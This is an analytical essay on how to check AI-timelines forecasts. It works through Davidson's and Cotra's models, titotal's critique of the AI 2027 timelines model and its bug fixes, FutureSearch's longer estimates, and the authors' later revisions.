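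The result depends on which part of the curve stays fixed. Suppose the time needed for AGI follows a lump-shaped curve with about two-thirds of the probability within a factor of two of the median. If its median is 299 years, as in Davidson's central case, the chance of AGI by 2036 given none by 2020 is 1.6%. If the curve instead matches that case's 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years, the chance by 2036 is about 7%. Davidson's limit of a factor of two holds only in the second case.

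Hanson was therefore right that the shape matters at early dates, but his objection doesn't show whether 4% is too high or too low. That depends on whether Davidson's evidence was about the first century of research or about the median. Davidson mostly used periods of 50 and 100 years when choosing the first-trial probability, which favours his side. He also noted that fixing the chance over 500 years could make the 2036 figure much lower.

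Davidson listed 11 other families of distribution that he thought might be reasonable but hadn't tested. He had spent nearly all his time working within the framework and said his defence of it wasn't watertight.

### False precision

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed a draft with a final probability of 7.3%. They said the decimal place hid how vague the question was and how many of the inputs came from judgment. They wanted a wider range and raised the possibility that no exact probability was justified.

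In the published report, Davidson rounded his central figure to 8%. He wrote that he considered only the first significant figure meaningful and gave a second to make some of the tables easier to read. One of the final tables still gives 7.5%.

Rounding resolves the complaint about the decimal place, but Hájek and Strasser also made a point about what a range means. Davidson's range contains values that different people could reasonably choose, though each person would still choose one number. On the alternative view, the evidence doesn't support any single number, and a careful person's belief is spread over the range. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends a general form of this view, arguing that people should sometimes decline to say whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely.

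Whether a forecast supports a best guess or only a range matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Davidson's 8% for AGI is a little below Karnofsky's 10% threshold for transformative AI, but his range extends well above and below that threshold. Someone who accepts 8% as a best guess can compare it with 10%, while someone who thinks only the range is justified can't say whether the threshold has been met and needs another way to decide.

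In a later forum discussion, a commenter described all three published reviews of the report as strongly negative, because someone who agreed with them wouldn't use its reasoning to make decisions as Karnofsky did. Davidson disagreed about two of them. He said that Hájek and Strasser had objected to excessive precision, and Halpern to using a single probability measure. In the passages quoted, he said, they hadn't claimed that his estimate was too high or too low. His description of the passages is fair, but a reviewer can show that readers shouldn't rely on an estimate in a particular way without arguing that it should be higher or lower.

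### Halpern's objection and the regret example

Halpern illustrated his objection to a single probability by comparing a coin known to be fair with a coin nobody knows anything about. A forecaster who has to give one probability of heads will say 50% for both, which hides how much better they understand the first coin. Averaging the versions of Davidson's model into one probability discards the same kind of information.

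Halpern would keep the weighted distributions separate and choose the action that minimises weighted expected regret, following a rule he had developed with a colleague. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action available in the same circumstances.

In his reply, Davidson illustrated the rule with a decision about whether to invest in AI safety research. The numbers are payoffs in arbitrary units.

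| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose there are five equally weighted probability distributions. In four of them AGI is certain to be far away, and in the fifth it is certain to be near. Averaging them gives a 20% chance that AGI is near. If the payoff from investing is 3 when AGI is near and 0 when it is far away, the expected payoff is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. The payoff from not investing is always 1, so someone who maximises the expected payoff won't invest.

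The other rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. If AGI is far away, investing yields 0 when not investing would have yielded 1, a regret of 1. If AGI is near, not investing yields 1 when investing would have yielded 3, a regret of 2. Someone following this rule will therefore invest.

The example shows that an average probability isn't enough to apply every sensible decision rule. It also shows a weakness in the regret rule. Halpern's rule scales the weights so that the largest is 1. If the four distributions that put AGI far away become a single distribution with four times the weight, the remaining distribution has a scaled weight of a quarter. Its regret of 2 then counts as 0.5, which is less than 1, so not investing becomes the better choice under the rule. Grouping the opinions differently reverses the decision even though there is no new information about AGI.

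Davidson thought further work on decision rules would be worthwhile. His published tables give the result for each definition of a trial as well as the average, so readers who supply the payoffs can use them to apply a different rule.

### Fixed inputs and lognormal curves

Compute-based reports can also hide uncertainty by fixing inputs at single values. Barnett and Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's model for doing this with inputs such as growth rates, and AI 2027's timelines model also fixes some of its inputs.

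Using a single fixed growth rate can understate the chance of early dates. Suppose effective compute has to grow by eight orders of magnitude. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, close to Cotra's assumption, this takes 20 years. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 0.25, 0.4 or 1, it takes 32, 20 or 8 years. The median is still 20 years, but the chance of getting there within ten years rises from zero to one in three. The highest of these rates is about what Epoch AI later measured. A range that included it would have given early dates more probability, even if Cotra had kept her central estimate.

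Modellers usually give an uncertain input a range and have a computer draw thousands of values from it. If the input could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, they often draw from a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This keeps every value above zero and makes a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally likely.

The average of a lognormal distribution can be much higher than its median. If a stage of development has an 80% chance of taking between 1 and 100 months, the median is 10 months and the average is about 50. The small chance of a very long delay accounts for the difference. A reviewer should check whether a report's headline date is an average or a median, especially when comparing it with another report's date.

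Modellers also have to decide whether errors in different inputs are correlated. Suppose three inputs are multiplied, and each has an 80% chance of being within a factor of ten of its median. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 54 of its median. If they are perfectly correlated, the factor is 1,000. Modellers who draw each input separately are assuming independence, but a boom in AI investment, for example, could raise spending, hardware production and research effort at once.

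Combining a lognormal compute requirement with steady exponential growth in effective compute creates another problem. The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the higher the forecast probability that it will arrive within the next year. Effective compute grows by the same amount each year on a logarithmic scale, so the arrival date follows a normal distribution. With a median of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years, for example, the chance of arrival in the following year is about 5% if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2050, and about 15% if it hasn't arrived by 2080.

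Davidson considered this unreasonable for a project of unknown difficulty, since centuries of failure should make people less confident. He accepted that a lognormal curve for computation might make sense if some amount would almost certainly be enough. Cotra intended the evolution anchor to be roughly such an amount, but Lin doubted that it was. Cotra's model partly avoids the problem by assigning a 10% probability to every anchor being too low. If computation passed all the anchors without producing transformative AI, that possibility would account for more and more of the remaining probability.

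### Combining the anchors

Reports with several component models also need a rule for combining them. For example, two independent anchors might each give a 30% chance of transformative AI by some date.

| Rule | What it assumes | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | One anchor is right, but nobody knows which | 30% |
| Either suffices | AI arrives when developers reach the lower requirement | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% |
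| Both necessary | AI arrives only when developers meet both requirements | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |

The second and third results hold only if the two anchors are independent. If the anchors always succeed or fail together, all three rules give 30%. If they never both succeed, "either suffices" gives 60% and "both necessary" gives zero.

Cotra used a mixture, which suits her three neural network anchors because the horizon length needed for the first transformative model can't be both a few seconds and several years. A mixture suits the evolution anchor less well if, as one forum commenter thought, that anchor is a soft upper limit. If evolution's computation would certainly be enough, it should cap the estimates from every other anchor, as under the "either suffices" rule. The third rule, under which both conditions must be met, suits obstacles of different kinds. If developers need both enough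 computation and suitable training data, and each has an independent 30% chance of being available by some date, the chance of having both by then is 9%.

David Roodman proposed a fourth method. He thought all of Cotra's frameworks were attempts to measure the same quantity, so a strict Bayesian would multiply their distributions point by point and rescale the result to total 100%. For two bell curves, this produces a third, centred at an average of their centres that gives more weight to the narrower curve.

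The methods differ most when the anchors disagree. Suppose the estimated requirement is centered on 10^31 FLOP under one anchor and 10^38 under another, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. An equal mixture of the two distributions has two peaks and gives a 37% chance that 10^32 FLOP is enough. Multiplying them gives a chance of about 1%, with a single narrow peak around 10^34.5 FLOP, a value that is unlikely under either anchor. Roodman acknowledged that multiplying could put the result in a "no-man's-land" between the original distributions.

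The commenters who disagreed with Roodman were right that Cotra's anchors aren't independent measurements of one thing, which is what multiplying the distributions would require. A reading from a second thermometer adds information about the temperature, but imagining a second way that AI might learn doesn't make anyone surer of the compute requirement.

Roodman mainly wanted Cotra to ask how such different estimates could be reconciled, rather than to multiply the curves. He suggested a single model with two levels of training. The lower level is the training of one network, which corresponds to an animal learning during its life. The upper level is the search for a good design, which corresponds to evolution or to the work of AI researchers. Instead of choosing between the lifetime and evolution anchors, forecasters would estimate how much of each kind of search AI needs. That estimate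 might be just as hard to make, but reviewers would have a more definite question to argue about.

### Whether six times more computation added 18 percentage points

Reviewers can also misread a distribution. One critic of Cotra's report claimed that her model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computation per dollar improved 144-fold, and a 52% chance if it improved six times as much. The critic thought it was nonsense for a factor of six to make such a large difference, and concluded that the model was highly flawed.

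The critic had misread the figures, which came from nostalgebraist's essay. The 34% was for no hardware improvement, and it was still substantial because spending and methods kept improving. The 52% was for an 864-fold hardware improvement (144 × 6), so the rise from 34% to 52% came from nearly three orders of magnitude of improvement.

| Improvement in computation per dollar | Chance by 2100 | Percentage points added per factor of ten |
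|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | – |
| 864 times | 52% | 6 |
| 86,400 times | 66% | 7 |
| 8,640,000 times | 78% | 6 |

The steps are nearly even, as expected of a model that spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude. On the mistaken reading, the first step would have added about 23 percentage points per factor of ten. The commenter who found the error disclosed being married to Cotra, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The critic corrected the essay.

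The correction doesn't show that the spread itself is reasonable. The same commenter thought Cotra's forecast came mostly from its broad distribution, which put about 5% of the probability in each order of magnitude. When effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, that adds roughly two percentage points a year. The commenter thought the strongest objection was that people could look at current AI systems and judge directly that they were much closer to transforming the world than such an even spread implies, and the second strongest was that people could judge them to be much further away.

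### Testing a report's distributions

A reviewer with a spreadsheet can run most of these checks in an afternoon:

1. Pick the probability that matters for the decision, such as the chance within ten years, and follow it through every test along with the median.
2. Recalculate it from the stated inputs. If the published information isn't enough to do so, ask the author for what is missing.
3. Replace each fixed input with a range. Run the model once with independent errors and once with errors that go together.
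4. Try a curve with a different shape, matching it to the original first at the median and then at an early date.
5. Ask whether the component models are rival explanations, alternative routes or joint requirements, and combine them accordingly.
6. Suppose the event still hasn't happened 30 years after the median, and see whether the chance for the following year is one the author would defend.
7. Before calling a result unstable, convert the change in the input into orders of magnitude.

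## Checking the equations and the code: the critique of AI 2027

Lifland and his co-authors published the code for their AI 2027 timelines model, only about 300 lines, so readers could check the simulation as well as its written description. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique almost as long as the original write-up. Titotal worked out the equations behind the code, plotted them against METR's data, ran them backwards in time, and looked in the code for each step of the written method. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors.

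For most of these tests, titotal used only the median value of each input. The authors later checked this shortcut and found that it made little difference to the dates.

### The two methods

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated the arrival of the superhuman coder in two ways. The first, time horizon extension, has five steps:

1. Start from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025.
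2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need.
3. Calculate how long AI will take to get there if the first doubling takes 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9).
4. Add about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones.
5. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

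For the threshold in step 2, Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time and Lifland's was 10 years, counting 2,000 hours as a year. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects at a real company could probably replace its programmers. He raised the figure to 10 years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were neither the best programmers nor familiar with the code. For step 3, Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth in time horizons, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

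The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the predicted date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters then repeat the time horizon calculation with a lower threshold of about half a working month, and add time for six further gaps, such as handling huge codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland gave this method significantly more weight than the first.

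Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, defended the forecast point by point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, but he was more worried about the thresholds than titotal was. He asked how two people who differed so much in the first method could agree on half a month in the second. This is partly because Lifland's 10 years already includes an allowance for the difficulties that the second method counts as separate gaps. Jurkovic made hardly any such allowance, so the two forecasters still disagree about how hard those difficulties are, even though they agree in the second method.

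### A curve that becomes infinite

Lifland and Jurkovic didn't give an equation for superexponential growth. They wrote only that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. To turn this into an equation, let H0 be the starting time horizon, T0 the time the first doubling takes, and a the reduction for each later doubling. The first n doublings then take:

t = T0 + T0(1 − a) + … + T0(1 − a)^(n−1) = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

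Rearranging gives (1 − a)^n = 1 − at/T0, and therefore n = ln(1 − at/T0) / ln(1 − a). The time horizon after n doublings is H0 × 2^n, so:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − at/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

When a is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T0/a, the bracket shrinks to zero and the time horizon becomes infinite. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months. The starting horizon and the threshold don't affect that date. The formula stops making sense beyond it, and when titotal entered a date in 2030, it returned a complex number.

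Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 working months is about 250 hours, a thousand times the starting horizon of 15 minutes. Reaching it takes ten doublings, or about 29 months on the curve. Lifland's threshold of 10 working years is 20,000 hours, 80 times longer than Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it only eight months later, after about 37 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the curve would reach the two thresholds more than two years apart.

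| Reduction per doubling | Months to 1.5 working months | Months to 10 working years | Months until infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

(These times leave out the adjustments in steps 4 and 5.)

The original model fixed the reduction at 10% in every superexponential run. The critique called this one of the model's most influential numbers and objected that it had no explanation or range. The table supports the claim that the number is influential. But when Lifland gave the reduction a range in a May 2025 update, the median moved by only about a month, because the effects of lower and higher values mostly cancelled out. The choice of 10% therefore matters much more to someone who thinks it is wrong than to someone who accepts it as the centre of a range.

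As a test, a Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the exponential runs needed 36 extra doublings, which add 13 years at 4.5 months each. The superexponential runs hardly changed. With median inputs, they reach a horizon of 10 working years in just under 45 months instead of 37.

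Mowshowitz agreed that this showed something was wrong, since nobody would give superhuman coders a 5.8% chance of arriving in 2025 if AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks. The AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, came out in December 2025. It argues that the test changes one input but wrongly keeps another fixed. If doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter time horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. The whole curve should move to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

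Under that rule, a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would imply a first doubling time of about 16 years, and AI would need roughly 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the nanosecond test well, but the code didn't enforce the rule, so anyone who changed only the starting horizon got a misleading result. The forecast still depends just as much on the 4.5 months and the 10%. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the dates move by a month or two, but rejecting the 10% moves them by years.

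### The case for faster and faster doublings

The original write-up offered little evidence for superexponential growth. One argument was that METR had measured a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, versus seven months since 2019. METR had warned that the faster rate might reflect a one-time gain from training models to carry out longer tasks. Even if the faster rate lasts, it could be a new exponential trend rather than the start of an accelerating one.

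A second argument, in a footnote, cited the shrinking delay between training and releasing models as evidence of acceleration. But a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it was. If GPT-4 waited seven months for release and later models waited one, the models were trained further apart than their release dates suggest. Mowshowitz thought titotal was right about this, and the authors withdrew the argument.

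Another reader accused AI 2027 of counting the same evidence twice. Its model already assumes that AI speeds up research, which by itself would shorten the doubling time, and it also used the recent shortening to justify a superexponential curve. Even the runs labeled exponential accelerate once the research speed-up is included. In December, its authors added a note to the write-up clarifying this, and said they relied mainly on conceptual arguments rather than the recent data.

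The first of those arguments concerns AI that is better than people at everything. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI that succeeds on at least 80% of the tasks people can do, at every length, has an infinite 80% time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The critique had dismissed infinite time horizons as unreasonable, arguing that a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. The AI 2027 authors replied that an infinite horizon only requires the AI to match people on tasks of every length, not to solve infinitely difficult problems.

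That reply addresses the objection to infinity but has little bearing on the next few years. Time horizons could grow exponentially until AI was close to surpassing people and only then accelerate. The authors acknowledged this possibility, but their best guess was that the acceleration would be noticeable earlier.

Their second argument is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes. These skills apply to almost any long project, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once. Mowshowitz found this persuasive and thought that someone who can sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten.

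The critic expected the reverse, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. A follow-up comment asked what would cause the improvement. On the median curve, AI goes from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, even before counting any help from AI researchers. Computing power, data and staff can't change much in that time. A person starting a much bigger project can spend years studying for it, but an AI company would have to train a new model.

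The model usually stops well before 1,000 years, so this example exaggerates the practical problem. But the doubling time is already less than four weeks by the time the curve reaches Lifland's 10-year threshold.

Lifland also tested the curve against his own intuitions by estimating how hard each doubling was, then working out what his estimates implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave a reduction of about 7% per doubling, while comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. He concluded that the model's curve accelerates too fast at short horizons relative to long ones, but he couldn't find an equally simple curve that fitted better. He still thought superexponential growth deserved more weight than the 45% he had originally given it.

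The exchange did not resolve this disagreement. AI 2027 makes a reasonable argument that time horizons will accelerate eventually. It offers much less support for a steady 10% reduction beginning in 2025, and its own estimates suggest a different shape.

### Running the research speed-up backwards

The most consequential mistake was in step 5. The model measures the work remaining in months of progress at the 2024 rate and lets AI shorten those months as it improves. In the original code, if P is the total amount of progress needed and p the amount already made, algorithmic progress runs at a speed of:

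v = v0 × (vf / v0)^(p/P)

The starting speed, v0, is about 1.1. The speed once a superhuman coder exists, vf, is 5.5 for Jurkovic and 8.5 for Lifland. The code then averages v with 1, because AI 2027 assumes that half of AI progress comes from more computation, which AI wouldn't speed up.

The critique also applied the formula to the past by making p negative. With Jurkovic's inputs, the formula implied that research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. But Jurkovic had written that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them. Further back, v falls towards zero, which would mean that AI had once slowed researchers down. For the formula to give a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the speed at the superhuman coder milestone would have to be only 1.17.

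When the authors investigated for their December reply, they found a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the exponential growth only to the part of the speed above 1:

v = 1 + (v0 − 1) × ((vf − 1) / (v0 − 1))^(p/P)

Halfway to the superhuman coder, the original code gives Lifland's AI a speed of 3.06, while the intended formula gives 1.87. If the remaining work would take 60 months at the 2024 rate, the original code reduces this to about 31 months after averaging with computation, and the intended formula reduces it to about 39. Fixing the bug in the full simulation moved the median nine months later.

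The intended formula approaches 1 when run backwards and never falls below it. The authors compared it with estimates of how much research had been sped up by earlier AI models, made by six people including Lifland and Kokotajlo, and found a reasonable match. The corrected model therefore matches its authors' beliefs about the past, which titotal had found the earlier version did not. This doesn't show that those beliefs are right, because all six people worked on AI 2027 or were connected with the project, and nobody had measured the speed-ups.

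The bug also explains much of a related complaint, that on titotal's graphs the superexponential curve fitted METR's past measurements badly once the research speed-up was included. With the bug fixed, that curve fits much better, while the exponential curve fits the three earliest models worse. The AI 2027 team admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. If they had, they would have found the bug.

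Mowshowitz accepted the calculation but wasn't sure how much it mattered. AI help might be worth little until AI could work without constant supervision, and then quickly become worth a lot, so a small speed-up in the past is compatible with a large one later. He also thought that a curve describing a future change needn't fit the past. But he acknowledged that the authors' formula contained no such threshold, and he concluded that they needed to rework it.

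### A benchmark fit that the simulation didn't use

For the second method, which is named partly after RE-Bench, the write-up shows an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores on that benchmark. The curve predicts when AI will reach 1.5, roughly the score of the best human. An S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, which is hard to estimate before progress has clearly begun to slow. AI 2027 assumes a ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit put it well below 1.5 and suggested that AI had nearly reached it already. Titotal didn't believe this result either, and offered it as proof that the data couldn't settle where the ceiling is.

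AI 2027 reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the forecast date by only about half a year. But every ceiling tested was above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the required score. The forecasters defended 2.0 as a judgment based on METR's estimates of the highest possible scores and on scores people had already achieved. That is more sensible than using a fit that puts the ceiling below scores people have reached. Mowshowitz thought the argument was a waste of time because any ceiling comfortably above human performance gives similar dates.

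titotal found that the code did not contain the fitted curve. The simulation drew the date from ranges that the forecasters had typed in.

| Source of the RE-Bench date | 80% range |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |

Titotal first called this a falsehood, believing that the write-up never mentioned the ranges. They were in one of its tables, and titotal apologised and withdrew the word. Titotal still objected that a reader would naturally assume the fit fed into the simulation. The authors said their ranges were "informed by" the fit, agreed that this hadn't been fully clear, and added a sentence to explain it.

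The critique also questioned why the method used RE-Bench at all. Using it meant the forecasters had to guess AI's time horizon, doubling time and effect on research at some future date, when they could have started from METR's measurements of current models. The forecasters largely agreed, said they had included the step partly because they were short of time, and left it out of their next model. They also conceded that the exponential runs were inconsistent, because an exponential trend has a constant doubling time and the runs assumed a shorter one after RE-Bench than before it. They thought correcting this would have made little difference, because the time horizon matters less in the second method.

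### The graph that didn't come from the model

The AI 2027 website showed METR's data with a line rising steeply towards March 2027, when the scenario's superhuman coder appears. The authors shared versions of this graph on social media, and when results for new AI models fell near the line, they described them as consistent with the forecast.

Neither method had produced the line. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the model used 10%. The first version also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest models in METR's data, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better. After titotal asked about the line, Lifland plotted it against real simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it wasn't representative.

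The AI 2027 team later found that the line didn't match its caption either. The code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon, not to each doubling of the time horizon itself. They apologised and published a revised graph that included real runs.

They also argued that the mistake had made their case look weaker. The line was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new results that only matched the line were ahead of the model. This is correct, but as they acknowledged, those results mostly showed how fast time horizons were doubling at the time and gave little evidence about whether the doublings would keep getting faster. A reader who took the line for the model's prediction couldn't have used new results to test the model properly in either direction.

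### Fitting other curves to the same 11 points

METR's data at the time covered 11 models, very few for choosing between curves. To demonstrate this, titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each. One was the superexponential curve from AI 2027 with new values: a start of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of about 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4%. The other accelerates more gently and never becomes infinite. Both fitted the past almost equally well, but by 2030 the first reaches infinity and the second reaches a time horizon of a few months.

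The critique then presented six curves, each based on a plausible argument about which data points to trust, and reported when they crossed the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Story | Crosses 1.5 working months | Crosses 10 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster trend since 2024 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
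| Gentler acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress soon levels off | Never | Never |

The critic endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely. The published model has at least nine adjustable inputs, and titotal doubted that anyone could justify so many with so little data. Lifland replied that factors such as AI's effect on research would influence the date whether or not he modelled them. If he left them out, he would have to adjust for them afterwards by intuition, and readers couldn't see how he had done it.

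The authors liked the six stories and said the section would have fit on their own blog. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought people were, if anything, underestimating the uncertainty. He added that this uncertainty raises the chance of very early dates as well as late ones. None of them thought METR's data could determine which curve was right, but they disagreed about whether arguments from outside the data were strong enough to do so.

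### What the corrections did to the forecast

The AI Futures Project paid bounties of $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, another reader who had examined the model. With Lifland's inputs, the first method's median had been August 2027. In May 2025, changes that Johnson suggested or inspired moved it to February 2029. Most of that shift came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, using the same assumption as Davidson's compute-centric model. Fixing the speed-up bug then moved the median to November 2029.

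The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In his first response, Lifland had written that the criticisms wouldn't significantly change his overall median. He later edited the comment to say that they plausibly would.

Throughout the exchange, the authors maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they had never claimed that 2027 was their median. A comment on Mowshowitz's analysis pointed out that the website's first footnote described the scenario as roughly the most likely case, with medians somewhat later. A 30% chance is a serious possibility, so the corrections didn't refute the authors' main claim. But the 30% depends on giving substantial weight to superexponential growth. Lifland estimated that someone who rejected superexponential growth entirely, but accepted the rest of the updated model, would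 arrive at a lower probability, though still above 10%.

The critic mostly left the six gaps in the second method out of the audit, regarding them as guesses about future technology that were outside a physicist's expertise. The forecasters later found a mistake in that part themselves. Lifland had estimated that making the AI fast and cheap enough would take about seven months, but he had confused the cost of each task with the number of copies a company could run. Without that error, his estimate would have been about nine months using one set of data and almost two years using another.

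Several of titotal's objections led to changes that both sides accepted, including changes to the speed-up formula, the RE-Bench step, the graph and the argument about release dates. The two sides did not resolve titotal's broader complaint that neither data nor strong theory supported the shape of the curve.

### Whether a flawed model can guide decisions

At the end of the critique, titotal argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model like this. Titotal wrote that people in physics expect a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching data before they act on it, and that the AI 2027 model had neither. The critic declined to offer another forecast and recommended plans that would work however AI develops.

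Lifland answered that people can't avoid acting on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a lot now for benefits spread over a career. If they ignore AI because it is too speculative, they are in effect assuming AGI is far away, and if they avoid all long commitments because the future is uncertain, they are assuming it could be near. He preferred to write down a probability, such as a 10% chance that AGI arrives before graduation, and then decide whether the degree would still be worth it.

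Mowshowitz made the same point about decisions and thought titotal was judging an AI forecast by the standards of a model for landing on the moon. He agreed with Lifland that the criticisms changed the dates but not the basic picture, though he guessed that progress would be slower than AI 2027 predicted. In his own model, he would have kept something like the first method, with wider ranges and an uncertain starting point for the acceleration, and used the detailed gaps only to inform his intuition.

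One reader accepted nearly all of titotal's technical points but rejected the conclusion. The people changing their lives because of AI 2027 were mostly doing things like saving less for retirement, delaying having children or leaving a degree to work on AI safety. The reader considered these reasonable hedges, most of which people could recover from if AI took decades. In AI policy, a plan that works on any timeline may not exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years should work with the current government, while someone who expects it in 30 years should spend time building expertise, and a compromise might do badly in both cases.

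These arguments show that people need some estimate of when AI will arrive, but not that this model gives a better one than a simpler method. A reader dissatisfied with the authors' first response explained the problem well. If thoughtful forecasters find a date plausible and can build a model that agrees, that is some evidence for the date, but of a different kind from a direct extrapolation of measured trends. People who mistake one for the other will trust the date too much. Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer to the write-up saying that it relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

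### FutureSearch's longer forecast

The original report already contained one serious challenge to the dates. FutureSearch, the forecasting group that helped produce it, used the second method with its own estimates and got a median of 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After considering factors outside the model, its forecasters moved their median to 2033, with an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

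In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch called the two-step approach clever and preferred it to forecasting by intuition. It used the same dates for RE-Bench as Lifland, but disagreed with him mainly about the gaps that follow. The table gives each median estimate in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap to cross after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
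| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised work at AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master longer tasks sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did. Its later date comes from the remaining rows, which add up to about 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. (These totals are rough because they add medians of estimates that are skewed towards long delays.) A reader could accept rapid growth in time horizons and still expect superhuman coders in the 2030s.

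The largest difference is feedback. RE-Bench lets an AI check its score at any time, and AI agents did so about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting a first attempt and checking whether the score improved. At a real company, an AI would have to work out what dozens of people wanted, often without a score and while their priorities changed. Lifland thought that an AI capable of very long projects would already have learned most of the skills for this. FutureSearch was less sure, and also expected it to be hard to divide a project among a team of agents and combine their work.

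These estimates avoid most of titotal's objections to the superexponential curve, but they are no easier to verify. The remark by titotal that nobody can test guesses about a technology that doesn't exist applies equally to FutureSearch's estimate of 18.3 months and Lifland's estimate of 6 months.

FutureSearch has kept *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) online as originally published, as a record of its predictions. A year after the scenario came out, FutureSearch recalled that it had seemed far-fetched and that they had expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow things down. But many of the scenario's specific predictions about AI companies, their models and the US government now looked "scarily close" to what had happened, and the writer was revising the forecasts.

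## How authors have revised their models after criticism

In August 2022, two years after releasing her report, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had broadened her definition of transformative AI to include AI able to automate AI research, and she had become more optimistic that short-horizon training would work. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often, with a new model in December 2025 and three updates in 2026. The table gives its authors' median dates for the automated coder, except in the last row.

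| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – | New model of AI's effect on research |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | New ways to estimate the requirement |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Same | Same | METR's report on Anthropic |

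(The December dates are the ones the team gave in April. They are a few months earlier than those in its original announcement.)

### Changes due to criticism and changes due to data

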